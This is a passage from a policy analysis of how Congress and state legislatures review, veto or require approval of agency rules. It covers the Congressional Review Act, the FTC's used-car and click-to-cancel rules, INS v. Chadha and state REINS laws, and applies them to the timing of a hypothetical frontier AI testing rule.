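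Finishing a rule early prevents Congress from cancelling it, but an agency can still repeal it. Biden's limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants avoided disapproval under the Congressional Review Act, and the Trump administration then began repealing federal climate rules through ordinary rulemaking, which is slower.

### Were California's waivers rules at all?

The other nine cancellations in 2025 were of actions that the Biden administration had never sent to Congress. Three concerned California, which may set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal government if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver. The EPA had granted one waiver in 2023 and two in the last weeks of Biden's term. It treated each waiver as a decision on one state's request, and GAO agreed in 2023 that such waivers were not rules under the Act.

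In February 2025, Trump's EPA submitted all three waivers to Congress as rules. GAO repeated its view, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its procedures, also concluded that the fast-track procedure did not apply. Republicans passed the resolutions anyway and Trump signed them.

The text of the Act favors GAO's reading, because it excludes rules "of particular applicability" and a waiver is a decision on one applicant's request. The better argument for the Republican position is the practical one that carmakers sell across the country, so a decision about a state as large as California can change what they build for everyone. But accepting it would bring many individual decisions under the Act, since a permit for one large company can also affect a national market.

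In the remaining six cancellations, Congress struck down federal land plans, the oldest from April 2022. Republicans asked GAO whether the plans were rules, GAO said they were, and its answer started the Senate's 60-day clock. The Regulatory Review points out that Congress could use the same method against any action dating back to 1996 that an agency never submitted to Congress.

In 2026 Republicans extended the practice to a public land order from January 2023 that had banned mining on about 225,000 acres near a Minnesota wilderness. The office of Rep. Stauber, who sponsored the resolution, said the Biden administration had failed to send the order to Congress properly and the Trump administration had corrected the error. Opponents objected that the order was not a rule and warned, in the Congressional Record, that future majorities could undo old leases and permits the same way. The Senate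 set the objection aside 51 to 48, according to Congress Docket. It passed the resolution 50 to 49, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mining Ban Near Minnesota Wilderness Area Repealed by Senate* (2026). Trump signed it on April 27, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.J.Res. 140 Signed into Law* (2026).

On December 3, 2026, the Senate voted 51 to 46 for a resolution to cancel another EPA decision about California, this one on pollution from ships in port. Incumbent, which tracks congressional votes, records in *H.J. Res. 210* (2026) that only two Republicans voted against the resolution. It then needed the president's signature.

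The Act bars judicial review of actions taken under it, so a Senate majority may have the final say on what counts as a rule. If an AI regulator lists its current tests in guidance and never submits that guidance to Congress, a hostile majority could cancel it years later. Submitting every document that could plausibly count as a rule would start a limited review period, after which Congress could no longer use the ordinary procedure to cancel those documents. Licenses for outside verifiers and orders halting a single model were traditionally outside the Act, but after the California votes an agency can't be sure they still are.

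### The calendar for a frontier AI rule begun in 2027

Suppose an agency starts work on the testing rule on January 1, 2027. As in the earlier invented example, drafting and public comment take 12 months and White House review takes another 3. The agency would publish the rule and submit it to Congress at the start of April 2028, and the rule would take effect in June.

The next change of president comes on January 20, 2029. The late-term window before it will probably open in August 2028, since it opened on August 16 in 2024. Nobody can know the exact date in advance. *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning of the Congressional Review Act "Lookback" Period* explains that the Congressional Research Service counts back 60 days of meetings in each chamber from final adjournment and uses the earlier date. An agency finishing a rule in July 2028 would therefore have to guess how often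 Congress would meet that autumn.

| Work begins | Unplanned delay | Rule reaches Congress | Position in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | None | April 2028 | Outside the late-term window |
| January 2027 | 5 months | September 2028 | Open to cancellation |
| June 2027 | None | September 2028 | Open to cancellation |
| January 2027 | 12 months | April 2029, if at all | The new administration decides whether to issue it |

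If the agency starts in January, it has about four and a half months to spare. OIRA could use up that time by holding the rule for less than eight months, and it held the silica proposal for 30 months.

A rule submitted in September 2028 would come up for a second review after the new Congress had met for 15 days. The Senate would then have 60 session days to use its fast-track procedure. If it met 15 days a month, the chance to cancel the rule by simple majority would last until about early June 2029. By then the rule might have been in force for half a year, and developers would have spent money complying with it.

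The risk of cancellation jumps in August instead of rising gradually with each month of delay. Suppose the rule's opponents have a 40% chance of winning the presidency and both chambers in 2028, and a 25% chance of canceling the rule if they do. A rule submitted in September then has a 10% chance of being canceled (0.4 × 0.25). The same rule submitted in June has a chance close to zero, because the fast-track period would normally have run out before the new president took office.

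Congress could reduce this risk by setting the agency's deadline well before August of an election year. If lawmakers passed the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, its 180-day deadline would require the first rules that same year, so the agency could finish several months late and still be well ahead of August 2028.

Updates would be harder to protect. If an agency discovered a new danger in September 2028, it could revise its tests immediately, but Congress might cancel the revision, which would also restrict later rules. The agency could instead wait until after the inauguration, but that would leave the old tests in force for several months, and a new administration might drop the revision.

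### Does the reissue ban close a subject for good?

The Act does not define "substantially the same". In 2002, after the ergonomics vote, the Congressional Research Service said it was uncertain how broadly the ban applied, and it said so again in a later assessment of the Act's first decade.

On a broad reading, Congress's rejection of the testing rule would stop the agency from requiring any tests before release. On a narrower reading, the agency could not reissue much the same requirements, but it could still write a rule that covered fewer developers or replaced government tests with independent ones, if the changes were large enough.

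The Act's deadline provision also supports the narrow reading. If a statute or court had set a deadline for the cancelled rule, the agency gets a new deadline one year after the resolution becomes law. Congress would have had little reason to allow another year if it expected the agency to abandon the subject. So if an AI law required a testing rule by a fixed date, the agency would still have to issue one after a resolution cancelled the first.

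The courts have only begun to settle the question. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recently read the ban narrowly, according to an article in The Regulatory Review. The article's authors belong to an organization that has urged another appeals court to do the same. Other courts could read the ban differently.

Even under a narrow reading, the ban can discourage an agency for years. Developers could challenge the second testing rule as too similar to the first, so agency lawyers would probably want large changes even where the original design was best. The agency would also have to repeat the whole process, which took 15 months in the example. Supporters would need a new statute to restore the original rule exactly, and opponents could filibuster that statute even though they had cancelled the rule by simple majority.

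Members of Congress sometimes seek to cancel a rule mainly to stop the agency from issuing a similar one. In November 2026 a federal judge vacated a Trump administration rule that limited how long foreign students could stay. The Senate still voted the following month on a resolution against the rule, which could have prevented the administration from issuing a similar one if it had succeeded. The resolution failed 46 to 52, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's four-year student visa cap faces fresh challenge* (2026).

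### Why a president's own rules are nearly safe

At least 42 of the 43 cancelled actions came from an earlier administration. The exception was a 2017 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent agency whose director President Obama had appointed, so Trump could sign the resolution without rejecting his own officials' work. Such exceptions should become rarer after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

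Resolutions under the Act cannot be filibustered but can be vetoed, so the Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 will be able to pass them but not override a veto on their own. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* counts 17 resolutions that failed after a presidential veto. Congress might still briefly delay a new major rule without an override, because a veto can extend the wait before the rule takes effect by up to 30 session days.

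The nuclear rules are an example of this protection. Those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission submitted in the autumn of 2026 will probably be open to a second review when the new Congress meets. Democrats could pass resolutions against them, but Trump, who ordered the rewrite of the rules, would almost certainly veto those resolutions. The fast-track period for the rules should be long over by the time another president takes office in 2029. Any rules that Trump's agencies submit after August 2028 will be much more exposed to disapproval.

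Resolutions that cannot become law may still help voters. The Act's sponsors argued in the Congressional Record (1996) that review would let the public bring concerns about new rules to "politically accountable, elected officials". Thirty senators can force a resolution out of committee, so a minority can get a vote in the Senate, as Democrats did on the student rule. Each senator's position goes on record, and a president who vetoes a resolution publicly accepts responsibility for the rule.

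The same procedure gives voters little information about why Congress cancels a rule. A resolution names the rule and cancels it without explaining what was wrong, and ten hours of debate may not make up for that. Unlike an agency repealing a rule, Congress need not answer public comments or justify its decision to a court. The Washington Examiner's *How Congress can claw back its oversight power* (2026), an opinion piece, welcomed the 22 cancellations as a first step toward recovering power that Congress had given away. The Act does give elected members real control over a previous administration's rules, but a Congress without two-thirds majorities can do little more than object to the current president's rules.

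## The legislative veto and extra procedure at the Federal Trade Commission

A resolution under the Congressional Review Act needs the president's signature because the Supreme Court ended an easier method, the legislative veto, in 1983. Congress had given itself that veto over consumer protection rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and used it once, against a rule on used cars. Congress also made the FTC follow a much longer rulemaking procedure than most agencies do, and in 2025 a court voided a major FTC rule because the agency had skipped one of the added steps.

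### What Congress added in 1975 and 1980

The FTC's main statute bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a phrase broad enough to reach almost any business. In the 1960s the FTC began using this phrase to write rules for whole industries. A court upheld the practice, but many members of Congress worried about how much power the phrase gave the agency, according to ACUS's *Hybrid Rulemaking Procedures of the Federal Trade Commission* (1979). The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 confirmed the FTC's power to make such rules and attached conditions to it.

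Under ordinary notice and comment, an agency can decide from written comments alone. The 1975 Act required the FTC to hold an oral hearing if anyone asked for one. Affected parties could submit rebuttals and cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. The FTC also had to explain how common the unfair practice was and support its factual findings with "substantial evidence".

In 1980 Congress added more steps. The FTC had to publish an advance notice and send it to two congressional committees before proposing a rule. It also had to publish a preliminary analysis with the proposal, comparing the costs and benefits of the rule with those of the alternatives, and a final analysis with the final rule.

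The 1980 law also created the veto. The FTC had to send each final rule to both chambers, which could block it by passing a concurrent resolution within 90 days of continuous session. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president.

### The used car rule and the 1982 veto

The FTC's Seattle office began investigating used car sales in 1973. In the Magnuson-Moss Act, Congress ordered a rulemaking on used car warranties, and the FTC published its first proposal in January 1976. It heard more than 200 witnesses in six cities and built a record of 50,000 pages, according to FTC commissioner Patricia Bailey (1982) in *Congressional Veto of FTC Used Car Rule*. The record showed that dealers sold more than half of used cars "as is", and that many buyers did not know this meant they would have to pay for every repair.

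FTC staff first wanted dealers to inspect every car. In February 1979 the National Independent Automobile Dealers Association suggested a milder alternative, a window sticker listing "significant known defects". The FTC dropped the inspections and in August 1981 adopted a rule close to the association's suggestion.

The rule applied to anyone who sold more than five used cars a year. Each car had to have a sticker that gave the terms of any warranty, explained what "as is" meant and warned buyers not to rely on spoken promises. Dealers also had to disclose any of 52 listed defects they knew about.

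The dealers' associations opposed even this version. Their main objection was that dealers would have to inspect every car to protect themselves from liability, according to *The FTC's Used Car Rule*, a Congressional Research Service brief (Mulock, 1983). The FTC answered that it would never penalize a dealer for failing to inspect a car. The associations also found words such as "improper" and "abnormal" too vague to apply.

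The FTC sent the rule to Congress on September 9, 1981, and a member introduced a resolution against it two days later. The rule would have stood after 90 days in session without a vote, but GAO recorded that the session ended in December after 86 days, so the FTC had to submit the rule again in January 1982. The Senate rejected it on May 18 by 69 votes to 27, and the House followed on May 26 by 286 to 133.

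Dealers lobbied hard for the veto. Their largest association gave more than $1 million to congressional campaigns in 1980, according to *Used Car Rule*, a broadcast of the television news program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that 175 of the resolution's 206 House co-sponsors had received money from the association. Members who received its money were three times as likely to co-sponsor as those who did not. These figures do not prove that donations changed votes, since the association may have given to members who already agreed with it.

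The independent dealers mounted the largest lobbying effort against the disclosure duty, although their own association had suggested it, according to AP's *Senate rejects rule protecting used-car buyers*. Senator Bob Packwood, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, told colleagues that a veto would mean "we approve of cheats". The Reagan administration opposed the rule but spent little time fighting it.

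Requiring the president's signature would probably not have saved the rule. Reagan's officials already opposed it, and the majorities in both chambers were large enough to override a presidential veto. The roll calls let voters see which members had voted to block the rule.

### INS v. Chadha

Consumer groups challenged the used car veto, and in October 1982 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 8–0 that it was unconstitutional, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Appeals court overrides Congress' used car veto* (1982) reported. The Supreme Court settled the question the following June in *INS v. Chadha*, a case about immigration.

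Jagdish Rai Chadha stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation in 1974 because of the hardship it would cause. The law let either chamber of Congress overturn such a suspension, and in December 1975 the House overturned those of Chadha and five other people without a recorded vote.

The Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the House's vote was legislation because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. The Constitution requires legislation to pass both chambers and then go to the president for signature or veto, and the House resolution had done neither. On July 6, 1983, the Court affirmed the ruling on the used car veto, which both chambers had passed but never sent to the president.

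Justice White wrote in dissent that Congress had put legislative vetoes in nearly 200 statutes. Without them, he argued, Congress would have to write impossibly detailed laws or hand important decisions to agencies it could not control. He also thought it strange that an agency could make binding rules without a vote in either chamber, while Congress could not keep a check on those rules.

White's concern applies well to frontier AI because Congress cannot write every test into a statute. But the majority's decision still binds Congress, so a frontier AI law could not let one chamber, a committee, or both chambers acting without the president cancel a testing rule, reject a new coverage threshold, or lift an emergency order against a model.

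Congress has lawful alternatives to the legislative veto. It can delay rules while members consider them, set a sunset, or cancel rules by joint resolution, as it does under the Congressional Review Act. It can also adopt an approval requirement like the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would give each chamber much the same blocking power as the old one-chamber veto.

Congress would take a risk if it wrote an old-style veto into an AI law anyway. In *Chadha* the Court struck down the veto but left the attorney general's power to suspend deportations in place. A court could do the same to an AI law, leaving the regulator with broad powers that Congress had granted only because it expected to supervise their use.

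Committee vetoes continued informally after 1983. Congress still puts clauses in spending laws that require agencies to get the appropriations committees' approval before taking certain steps, such as moving money between programs. The clauses have no legal force after *Chadha*, but agencies usually comply because the same committees write their next budget. A few members of Congress could therefore slow an AI regulator's work without a public vote. Some state legislatures give committees formal power over rules under their own constitutions.

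### How the known-defects duty disappeared

The used car rule did not recover even after the courts declared Congress's veto void. In July 1983 the FTC voted 3–2 to reconsider the rule. Chairman James Miller, a Reagan appointee, had long opposed the duty to disclose known defects. Commissioner David Clanton had supported the rule but voted to reopen it because he thought the FTC should not ignore such an overwhelming vote in Congress, even an unconstitutional one. Commissioner Michael Pertschuk objected that nobody had offered "a mote of evidence" that the used car industry had changed.

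The dealers had also sued, and their case resumed. They told the appeals court that the FTC had never given them the required chance to comment on the known-defects duty. The FTC denied this but agreed to take the rule back for more comments, and in November 1984 it published a version without the duty.

The FTC had a substantial reason for the change. The duty might have discouraged inspections, because an honest dealer who inspected cars would have had to list their faults, while one who avoided looking could truthfully leave the sticker blank. *Statement on the Used Car Rule* (Bailey, 1984) still defended the duty as giving buyers the information they considered most important.

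Consumers Union, which publishes product tests, challenged the weaker rule. It argued that the FTC could remove the duty only through the full procedure, including cross-examination where appropriate. In *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Antonin Scalia (1986) rejected that argument because the law allowed a simpler process when a court had sent a rule back for more evidence. The FTC had taken five years and seven months to get from its first proposal to the 1981 rule, but it removed the rule's most contested duty 14 months after the court sent the rule back.

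The warranty sticker, which dealers had opposed much less, was still in the FTC's rules in 2015, but buyers never got the disclosure that caused the dispute.

### How much time the extra procedure takes

In *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, the law professor Jeffrey Lubbers (2015) found that new FTC rules took about five and a half years on average under the heavy procedure. Rules from before the 1975 Act had taken about three years, and later rules that Congress exempted from the heavy procedure took less than ten months.

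| Procedure | Rules counted | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Rules under the procedure used before the 1975 Act | 10 | 1,086 days (2.9 years) |
| New rules under the heavy procedure | 7 | 2,035 days (5.6 years) |
| Amendments under the heavy procedure | 9 | 1,922 days (5.3 years) |
| Ordinary notice and comment, 1993–2009 | 12 | 287 days |

These averages cover only finished rules. The FTC abandoned at least six others, including rules on hearing aids and health spas, after an average of more than eight and a half years. Between 1980 and 2015 it started only one new rule under the extra procedure, and that rule grew out of an existing one.

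The extra procedure is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Congress had specifically authorized the 12 quick rules, so the FTC did not have to establish from scratch that each practice was unfair and widespread. Some of the rules that went through the extra procedure tried to change how entire industries did business. FTC rulemaking was also slowing before 1975. The cigarette labeling rule of 1964 took 163 days, while two rules that the FTC finished in late 1975 took more than four years each. Later FTC leaders, such as Miller, had less interest in writing new rules.

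The gap is still too large to dismiss. The Administrative Conference of the United States examined eight proceedings in 1980 and found that an average of more than 27 months passed between the end of the hearing and the commissioners' first meeting to consider the rule. Much of that time went to sorting through enormous, badly organized hearing records.

### Click to cancel

In a negative option plan, a company keeps charging customers until they tell it to stop. The FTC's 1973 rule covers only plans that send a product each month unless the customer refuses it. In 2024 the FTC extended the rule to almost all subscriptions and required companies to make cancelling simple, a change known as the "click to cancel" rule.

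The FTC had already tried to make its procedure faster. In July 2021 it voted along party lines to relax the parts it controlled, and made its chair the chief presiding officer over rulemakings, according to American Action Forum's *The FTC and Magnuson-Moss Rulemaking*. It could not remove the steps Congress had written into law, such as the preliminary analysis it must publish for any rule likely to affect the economy by more than $100 million a year.

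The FTC did not prepare a preliminary regulatory analysis because it expected the rule's economic effect to be less than $100 million. While the rule was still a proposal, an administrative law judge found that the effect would exceed that amount (DLA Piper, 2025). The FTC finished the rule anyway.

On July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the whole rule. The FTC had argued that any mistake was harmless, but the court called its procedural failures "fatal", according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's Negative Option Rule for Procedural Violations* (2025) explains that the missing analysis had deprived companies of the chance to comment on alternatives. The court did not need to decide the challengers' other arguments, that the rule was too broad and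 that the FTC had not shown the practices to be common enough.

The FTC did not appeal. Its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had told Congress that the agency protects consumers best by suing companies rather than by "spending several years writing a rule". But in March 2026, the FTC restarted the rulemaking with an advance notice. It is building a new record and asking for data on how common the practices are, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026). The FTC said complaints had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025.

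The FTC does not appear to have proposed a new rule by early December 2026. If the rulemaking takes as long as the average amendment in Lubbers's study, it will finish in mid-2031, more than two years after the next change of president. New York City moved faster, and its own click-to-cancel rule took effect on October 1 (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

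### Do extra steps make rules sturdier?

Businesses that defend the heavy procedure see it as protection against an agency with a very broad mandate. NADA, the car dealers' association, accused the FTC of "repeatedly overstepping its authority" in *Unjustified Expansion of FTC Powers Could Harm Dealers, Consumers* (2010). Cross-examination might expose weak evidence before a court does, and the analysis the FTC omitted might have led it to a cheaper version of the click-to-cancel rule.

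But rules made under the heavy procedure did not reliably last. Courts set aside the FTC's vocational schools rule in 1979 and sent back all but one section of its eyeglasses rule in 1980. Counting the used car rule, three of the seven new rules in Lubbers's study lost all or much of their content within a few years of publication. The other four were still on the books in 2015.

Lubbers chose his comparison rules from those still in force, so his figures cannot show whether rules written under ordinary procedure fail less often. But rules written quickly can last, as the FTC's children's online privacy rule did. The agency wrote it in 190 days in 1999, and it was still in force 16 years later, after the presidency had changed parties twice. The 1973 subscription rule, which predates the extra procedure, returned to force when the court vacated its replacement. It has lasted more than 50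 years, although it does not cover most modern subscriptions.

Every compulsory step gives challengers another possible ground for a lawsuit. If each step carried, hypothetically, a 3% chance of an error serious enough to void the rule, a rule with four steps would have an 89% chance of avoiding such an error, and a rule with twelve would have a 69% chance. The eight extra steps would have to prevent many defeats on other grounds to offset the added risk.

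The Administrative Conference of the United States studied the extra procedure at Congress's request and concluded that it was "not an effective means of controlling an agency's discretion". The FTC's record mostly supports that conclusion. The preliminary analysis is the most defensible of the extra steps because it gives the public something specific to criticize while the agency can still change the rule. Congress could keep that benefit without having every mistake invalidate the rule, for example by letting a court leave a rule in force while the agency supplies a missing analysis.

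### The FTC in the AI bills

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would require AI developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. In the first version of her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the FTC was to write rules setting "minimum reasonable safeguards". Blackburn had not formally introduced the bill by January 2026, according to National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026).

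A later *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from the same office keeps the developers' duty but no longer mentions FTC rules on safeguards. It lets the FTC and state attorneys general enforce requirements on labeling AI-generated content. Without safeguard rules, lawsuits might be the only way for developers to learn what the duty requires.

Neither summary names a rulemaking procedure. Congress exempted each of the 12 quick rules in Lubbers's study from the Magnuson-Moss steps. If an AI law did not specify a procedure, developers could argue in court that the FTC had used the wrong one. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it would double about twice in the 287 days that an ordinary FTC rule took, and nearly 17 times in the average time a new rule took under Magnuson-Moss.

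## State legislatures that must approve rules or can suspend them

*INS v. Chadha* ended the legislative veto in Congress, but Congress may still require its own approval before a rule takes effect. The REINS Act would require this approval for every major federal rule. Congress has never passed it, but twelve states had enacted similar laws by July 2026. The legislatures of Idaho and West Virginia must approve all new rules, whatever they cost. In Wisconsin, a committee of ten legislators could suspend rules by itself until the state's supreme court ended that power in 2025.

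### The REINS Act

Under the Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny (REINS) Act, a major rule would have no force until Congress approved it by joint resolution, which the president could veto. If Congress did nothing, the rule would be blocked, whereas now it would take effect. Each resolution would automatically go to both chambers for a vote within 70 days, according to the Cato Institute (2022), which supports the bill.

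Members of Congress have introduced a version of the REINS Act in every Congress since 2009. The House passed one by 221 votes to 210 in June 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *REINS Act*. No version has passed the Senate, where it would need 60 votes. E&E News' *GOP renews deregulation push despite megalaw loss* reported that Republicans tried in 2025 to attach it to a budget bill that needed only a simple majority, but lost a dispute over Senate procedure. Congress Docket's *Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the current version, H.R. 142, since Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, introduced it on January 3, 2025. It will lapse in early January 2027, and the new Democratic majorities are unlikely to revive it.

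Supporters argue that elected legislators should take responsibility for costly rules. A lawyer quoted in Pacific Legal Foundation's *South Carolina reins in agency power with regulatory reform* (2026) said that "the people's representatives should have to vote on them".

Opponents of requiring congressional approval say Congress could then block a rule simply by not acting. Agencies issued 387 major rules in 2021, by the Cato Institute's count, so each chamber would have had to hold more than seven votes a week to approve them all. Cato suggests raising the cost threshold if members worry about the workload, and thinks votes on even the 50 most important rules would help.

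The John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina group that favors approval requirements, compared Florida's law with the disapproval procedure North Carolina then used. It said North Carolina legislators seldom cancelled a rule, even one they probably disliked, because drafting and passing a bill took too much time. In Florida, the same shortage of time can block a rule that needs the legislature's approval.

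A 2024 version of the REINS Act would also have covered guidance documents and exempted deregulatory actions, according to Ballotpedia's *House Judiciary's budget reconciliation bill considers REINS Act provisions*. Under that version, an agency would have needed a vote in Congress to issue the testing rule for frontier models but not to repeal it, so the rule would have been slower to create but no harder to remove.

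### Florida's million-dollar rules

Florida has used a cost trigger longer than any other state. The legislature passed the requirement in 2010 with little opposition, but Governor Charlie Crist vetoed it that May. He warned that nearly every rule would have to wait for an act of the legislature, according to Holland & Knight's *The 2010 Amendments to the APA* (2011). The legislature overrode the veto in November. The law took effect immediately and held up more than 700 proposed rules, most of them until the 2011 session, according to Radey's *Florida Insurance Report*.

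A Florida agency must prepare a cost statement if it expects a rule to raise regulatory costs by more than $200,000 within a year. The legislature must ratify the rule if the cost over five years exceeds $1 million in any of three categories: harm to growth, jobs or investment; harm to competitiveness; or the cost of compliance. The agency must submit the rule at least 30 days before the next regular session. An agency that misses this deadline has to wait about a year for the following session.

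Florida legislators avoided giving ratified rules extra legal protection. Miller explains in *Legislative rule ratification* that an unconditional approval might have turned the rule into a statute, which only the legislature could amend, and might have blocked lawsuits over mistakes in the rulemaking. The House therefore adopted a standard bill that lets the rule take effect and does nothing else. Opponents can still challenge the rule in court, and the agency can still repeal it through ordinary rulemaking.

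Congress could make the opposite choice for frontier AI by having its approval turn the testing rule into a statute. A hostile president could not then order an agency to repeal the rule, but the regulator could not update the tests without another Act of Congress. This form of approval would therefore suit lasting duties, such as the duty to test, better than a list of tests.

Florida's system seems to have run smoothly in its first four years. Few rules needed ratification, and the legislature promptly ratified them or decided not to proceed, according to the passages of Miller's article in the John Locke Foundation's *Florida rules throttle has been working since 2010* (2018). There appears to be no complete public count of the rules that the legislature has ratified, rejected or not acted on, so the share that fails is unknown.

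Florida legislators ratified two expensive backup-power rules after a hard-fought debate over alternatives, the outcome of which was uncertain. In 2017, Hurricane Irma cut the power at a nursing home in Hollywood, Florida, and a dozen residents died in the heat. Governor Rick Scott wanted nursing homes and assisted living facilities to keep backup generators and three days' fuel. The John Locke Foundation puts the estimated five-year costs at $125 million for nursing homes and $244 million for assisted living. Several facilities later got more time to comply.

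A governor supported the generator rules, which followed deaths that voters remembered. An AI testing rule would aim to prevent a first disaster, so fewer legislators might be willing to spend time on it.

Florida exempted emergency rules from ratification in 2011, which lets an agency act at once after a disaster. But under a 2025 law, if legislators do not ratify the permanent rule in time, the emergency rule expires and the agency must withdraw the permanent one.

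### Ten more states in three years

Wisconsin was the only state to follow Florida with a similar law before 2024. Ten more states did so between 2024 and June 2026. The table combines Ballotpedia's *REINS-style state laws* with its later reports and converts each trigger to a yearly average to make them comparable.

| State | Year adopted | Cost trigger | Yearly average | Who reviews the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
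| Indiana | 2024 | $500,000 over two years, cut from $1 million in 2026 | $250,000 | Budget committee |
| Kansas | 2024 | $1 million over five years | $200,000 | Legislature |
| Kentucky | 2025 | $500,000 over two years | $250,000 | Legislature |
| Louisiana | 2025 | $200,000 a year, or $600,000 over three years | $200,000 | Oversight committees |
| North Carolina | 2025 | $20 million over five years | $4 million | Legislature |
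| Oklahoma | 2025 | None; covers every permanent rule | Not applicable | Legislature |
| Utah | 2025 | $2 million over five years | $400,000 | Legislature |
| South Dakota | 2026 | $3 million over two years | $1.5 million | Committee, then possibly the legislature |
| Tennessee | 2026 | $1 million over five years | $200,000 | Legislature |
| South Carolina | 2026 | $1 million over five years | $200,000 | Legislature |

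Governors have often resisted these laws. Legislators in Florida, and later in Kansas, Kentucky and North Carolina, had to override vetoes to enact them. Governor Laura Kelly of Kansas objected that the requirement would delay rules, many of which protect Kansans' safety, Ballotpedia (2024) reported. In Arizona, Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed two such bills, and in November 2024 voters rejected a similar measure by 53.2% to 46.8%. But the idea sometimes wins support from both parties. South Carolina's bill passed 108–0 in the House and 40–0 in the Senate, according to Ballotpedia's *South Carolina adopts REINS-style state law, prohibits judicial deference* (2026).

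In April 2026, Kansas exempted technical amendments and certain prison rules from legislative ratification and other formal steps. An AI regulator would need a similar exemption for corrections to its tests, or small fixes would have to wait for the next session.

### The year Idaho's rules expired

Every rule in Idaho expires on July 1 unless the legislature extends it. *Legislative Oversight of Regulations*, Broughel and Scacchi's survey of all 50 states, observes that a one-year sunset like this works as an approval requirement. Idaho legislators used to renew the whole code in a single "going-home" bill at the end of each session, but in April 2019 they adjourned without passing it.

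A fairly uncontroversial Idaho bill would have renewed 736 chapters of rules, on subjects from school standards to immunization, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Legislative Inaction Means Idaho Governor Brad Little Can Renew Or Toss Thousands* (2019). When it did not pass, Governor Brad Little told agencies to republish the rules they needed as temporary rules. These took effect on June 30, a day before the old ones expired.

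Idaho agencies republished 595 chapters of rules, according to Idaho Education News' *Little republishes administrative rules* (2019). That was 141 fewer than before, but some of the missing chapters may have been merged into others. For example, the insurance department kept most of its rules with minimal changes but reorganized and renumbered them, according to Holland & Hart's *Idaho's Code of Administrative Rules*.

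Almost nothing changed for most businesses, but control over which rules survived shifted from the legislature to the governor, even though the procedure gives legislators the last word. Voters at least knew who had made the choice, and agencies took written comments on the republished rules.

Governor Little could restore the rules because the agencies still had the power to issue them. Under ARI's nine-year sunset, a federal AI regulator would lose its powers along with its rules, and a president alone could not restore either. Keeping restored rules in force for long has also become harder in Idaho. Under a 2026 law, an agency can re-adopt an expired temporary rule only in specific emergency conditions, according to Ballotpedia's *Five Republican trifecta states and one with divided government enact bills* (2026).

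### Ten legislators in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Joint Committee for Review of Administrative Rules could pause a rule, object to it before publication or suspend it afterwards. The committee blocked a ban on conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, for more than three years in total, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative's *Evers v. Marklein II*. The initiative's directors had filed a brief against the committee's powers.

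The committee suspended the ban in January 2023, and the ban took effect again when the legislature finished its 2023–24 session. The Wisconsin Examiner reported that the committee could then have suspended it again, any number of times. In 2023 the committee also indefinitely blocked an update that would have aligned the state's commercial building code with 2021 international standards.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had twice upheld a legislative committee's power to suspend rules. In 1992 it called legislative review "a cooperative venture" between legislators and agencies, and in 2020 it allowed repeated suspensions. According to the law firm Stafford Rosenbaum, Governor Tony Evers asked the court to overrule both decisions and follow the reasoning of *Chadha*. On July 8, 2025, in *Evers v. Marklein*, the court struck down all five statutes that gave the committee its powers.

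The Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down five laws by a 4–3 vote, according to Hamilton Consulting's *Separation of Powers and Rulemaking Dispute Continues*. Justice Brian Hagedorn agreed with the majority on narrow grounds but would not have struck down all five. To stop a rule, Wisconsin legislators must now pass a bill through both chambers and get the governor's signature. A governor can therefore protect an agency's rules with a veto, as a president can under the Congressional Review Act.

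Evers told agencies to send their rules for publication without waiting for committee review. They submitted 27, including 13 that legislators had not yet examined. Adam Neylon, the committee's co-chair, complained that the court had taken away the legislature's oversight of unelected officials. His complaint had some merit, but the ten legislators who had held up the building code answered only to voters in their own districts. In 2026 the legislature passed a bill that would have made every new rule expire after seven years, and Evers vetoed it.

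### Estimates near the trigger

The Foundation for Government Accountability (2023), which campaigns for approval requirements, says Florida's experience shows that such requirements slow the growth of government. A fall in new rules after 2010 would not be enough to prove this, because Florida also got a new governor less than two months after the override. Agencies have kept proposing rules, and one Republican legislator counted more than 16,000 proposals since 2015, according to Florida Politics' *Legislature OKs plan to require state agencies to review rules*.

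No independent study appears to have measured how approval requirements change the number, cost or timing of rules. Yackee and Yackee's 2025 survey of state agency leaders came too early to reflect most of the laws in the table.

An agency that wants to avoid a vote has a reason to keep its cost estimate below the trigger. In South Dakota, a legislative committee can recommend changes that bring a rule's cost below the state's $3 million trigger, according to Ballotpedia's *South Dakota enacts REINS law, first new REINS state in 2026* (2026). The agency might find a cheaper way to give the same protection, or it might drop the strictest requirement.

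In Tennessee, a legislative committee can order an independent analysis of any rule that the agency expects to cost $750,000 or more. That threshold is below the $1 million trigger, and legislators seem to have expected agencies to underestimate costs. In Oklahoma, the legislature's own fiscal office analyzes major rules.

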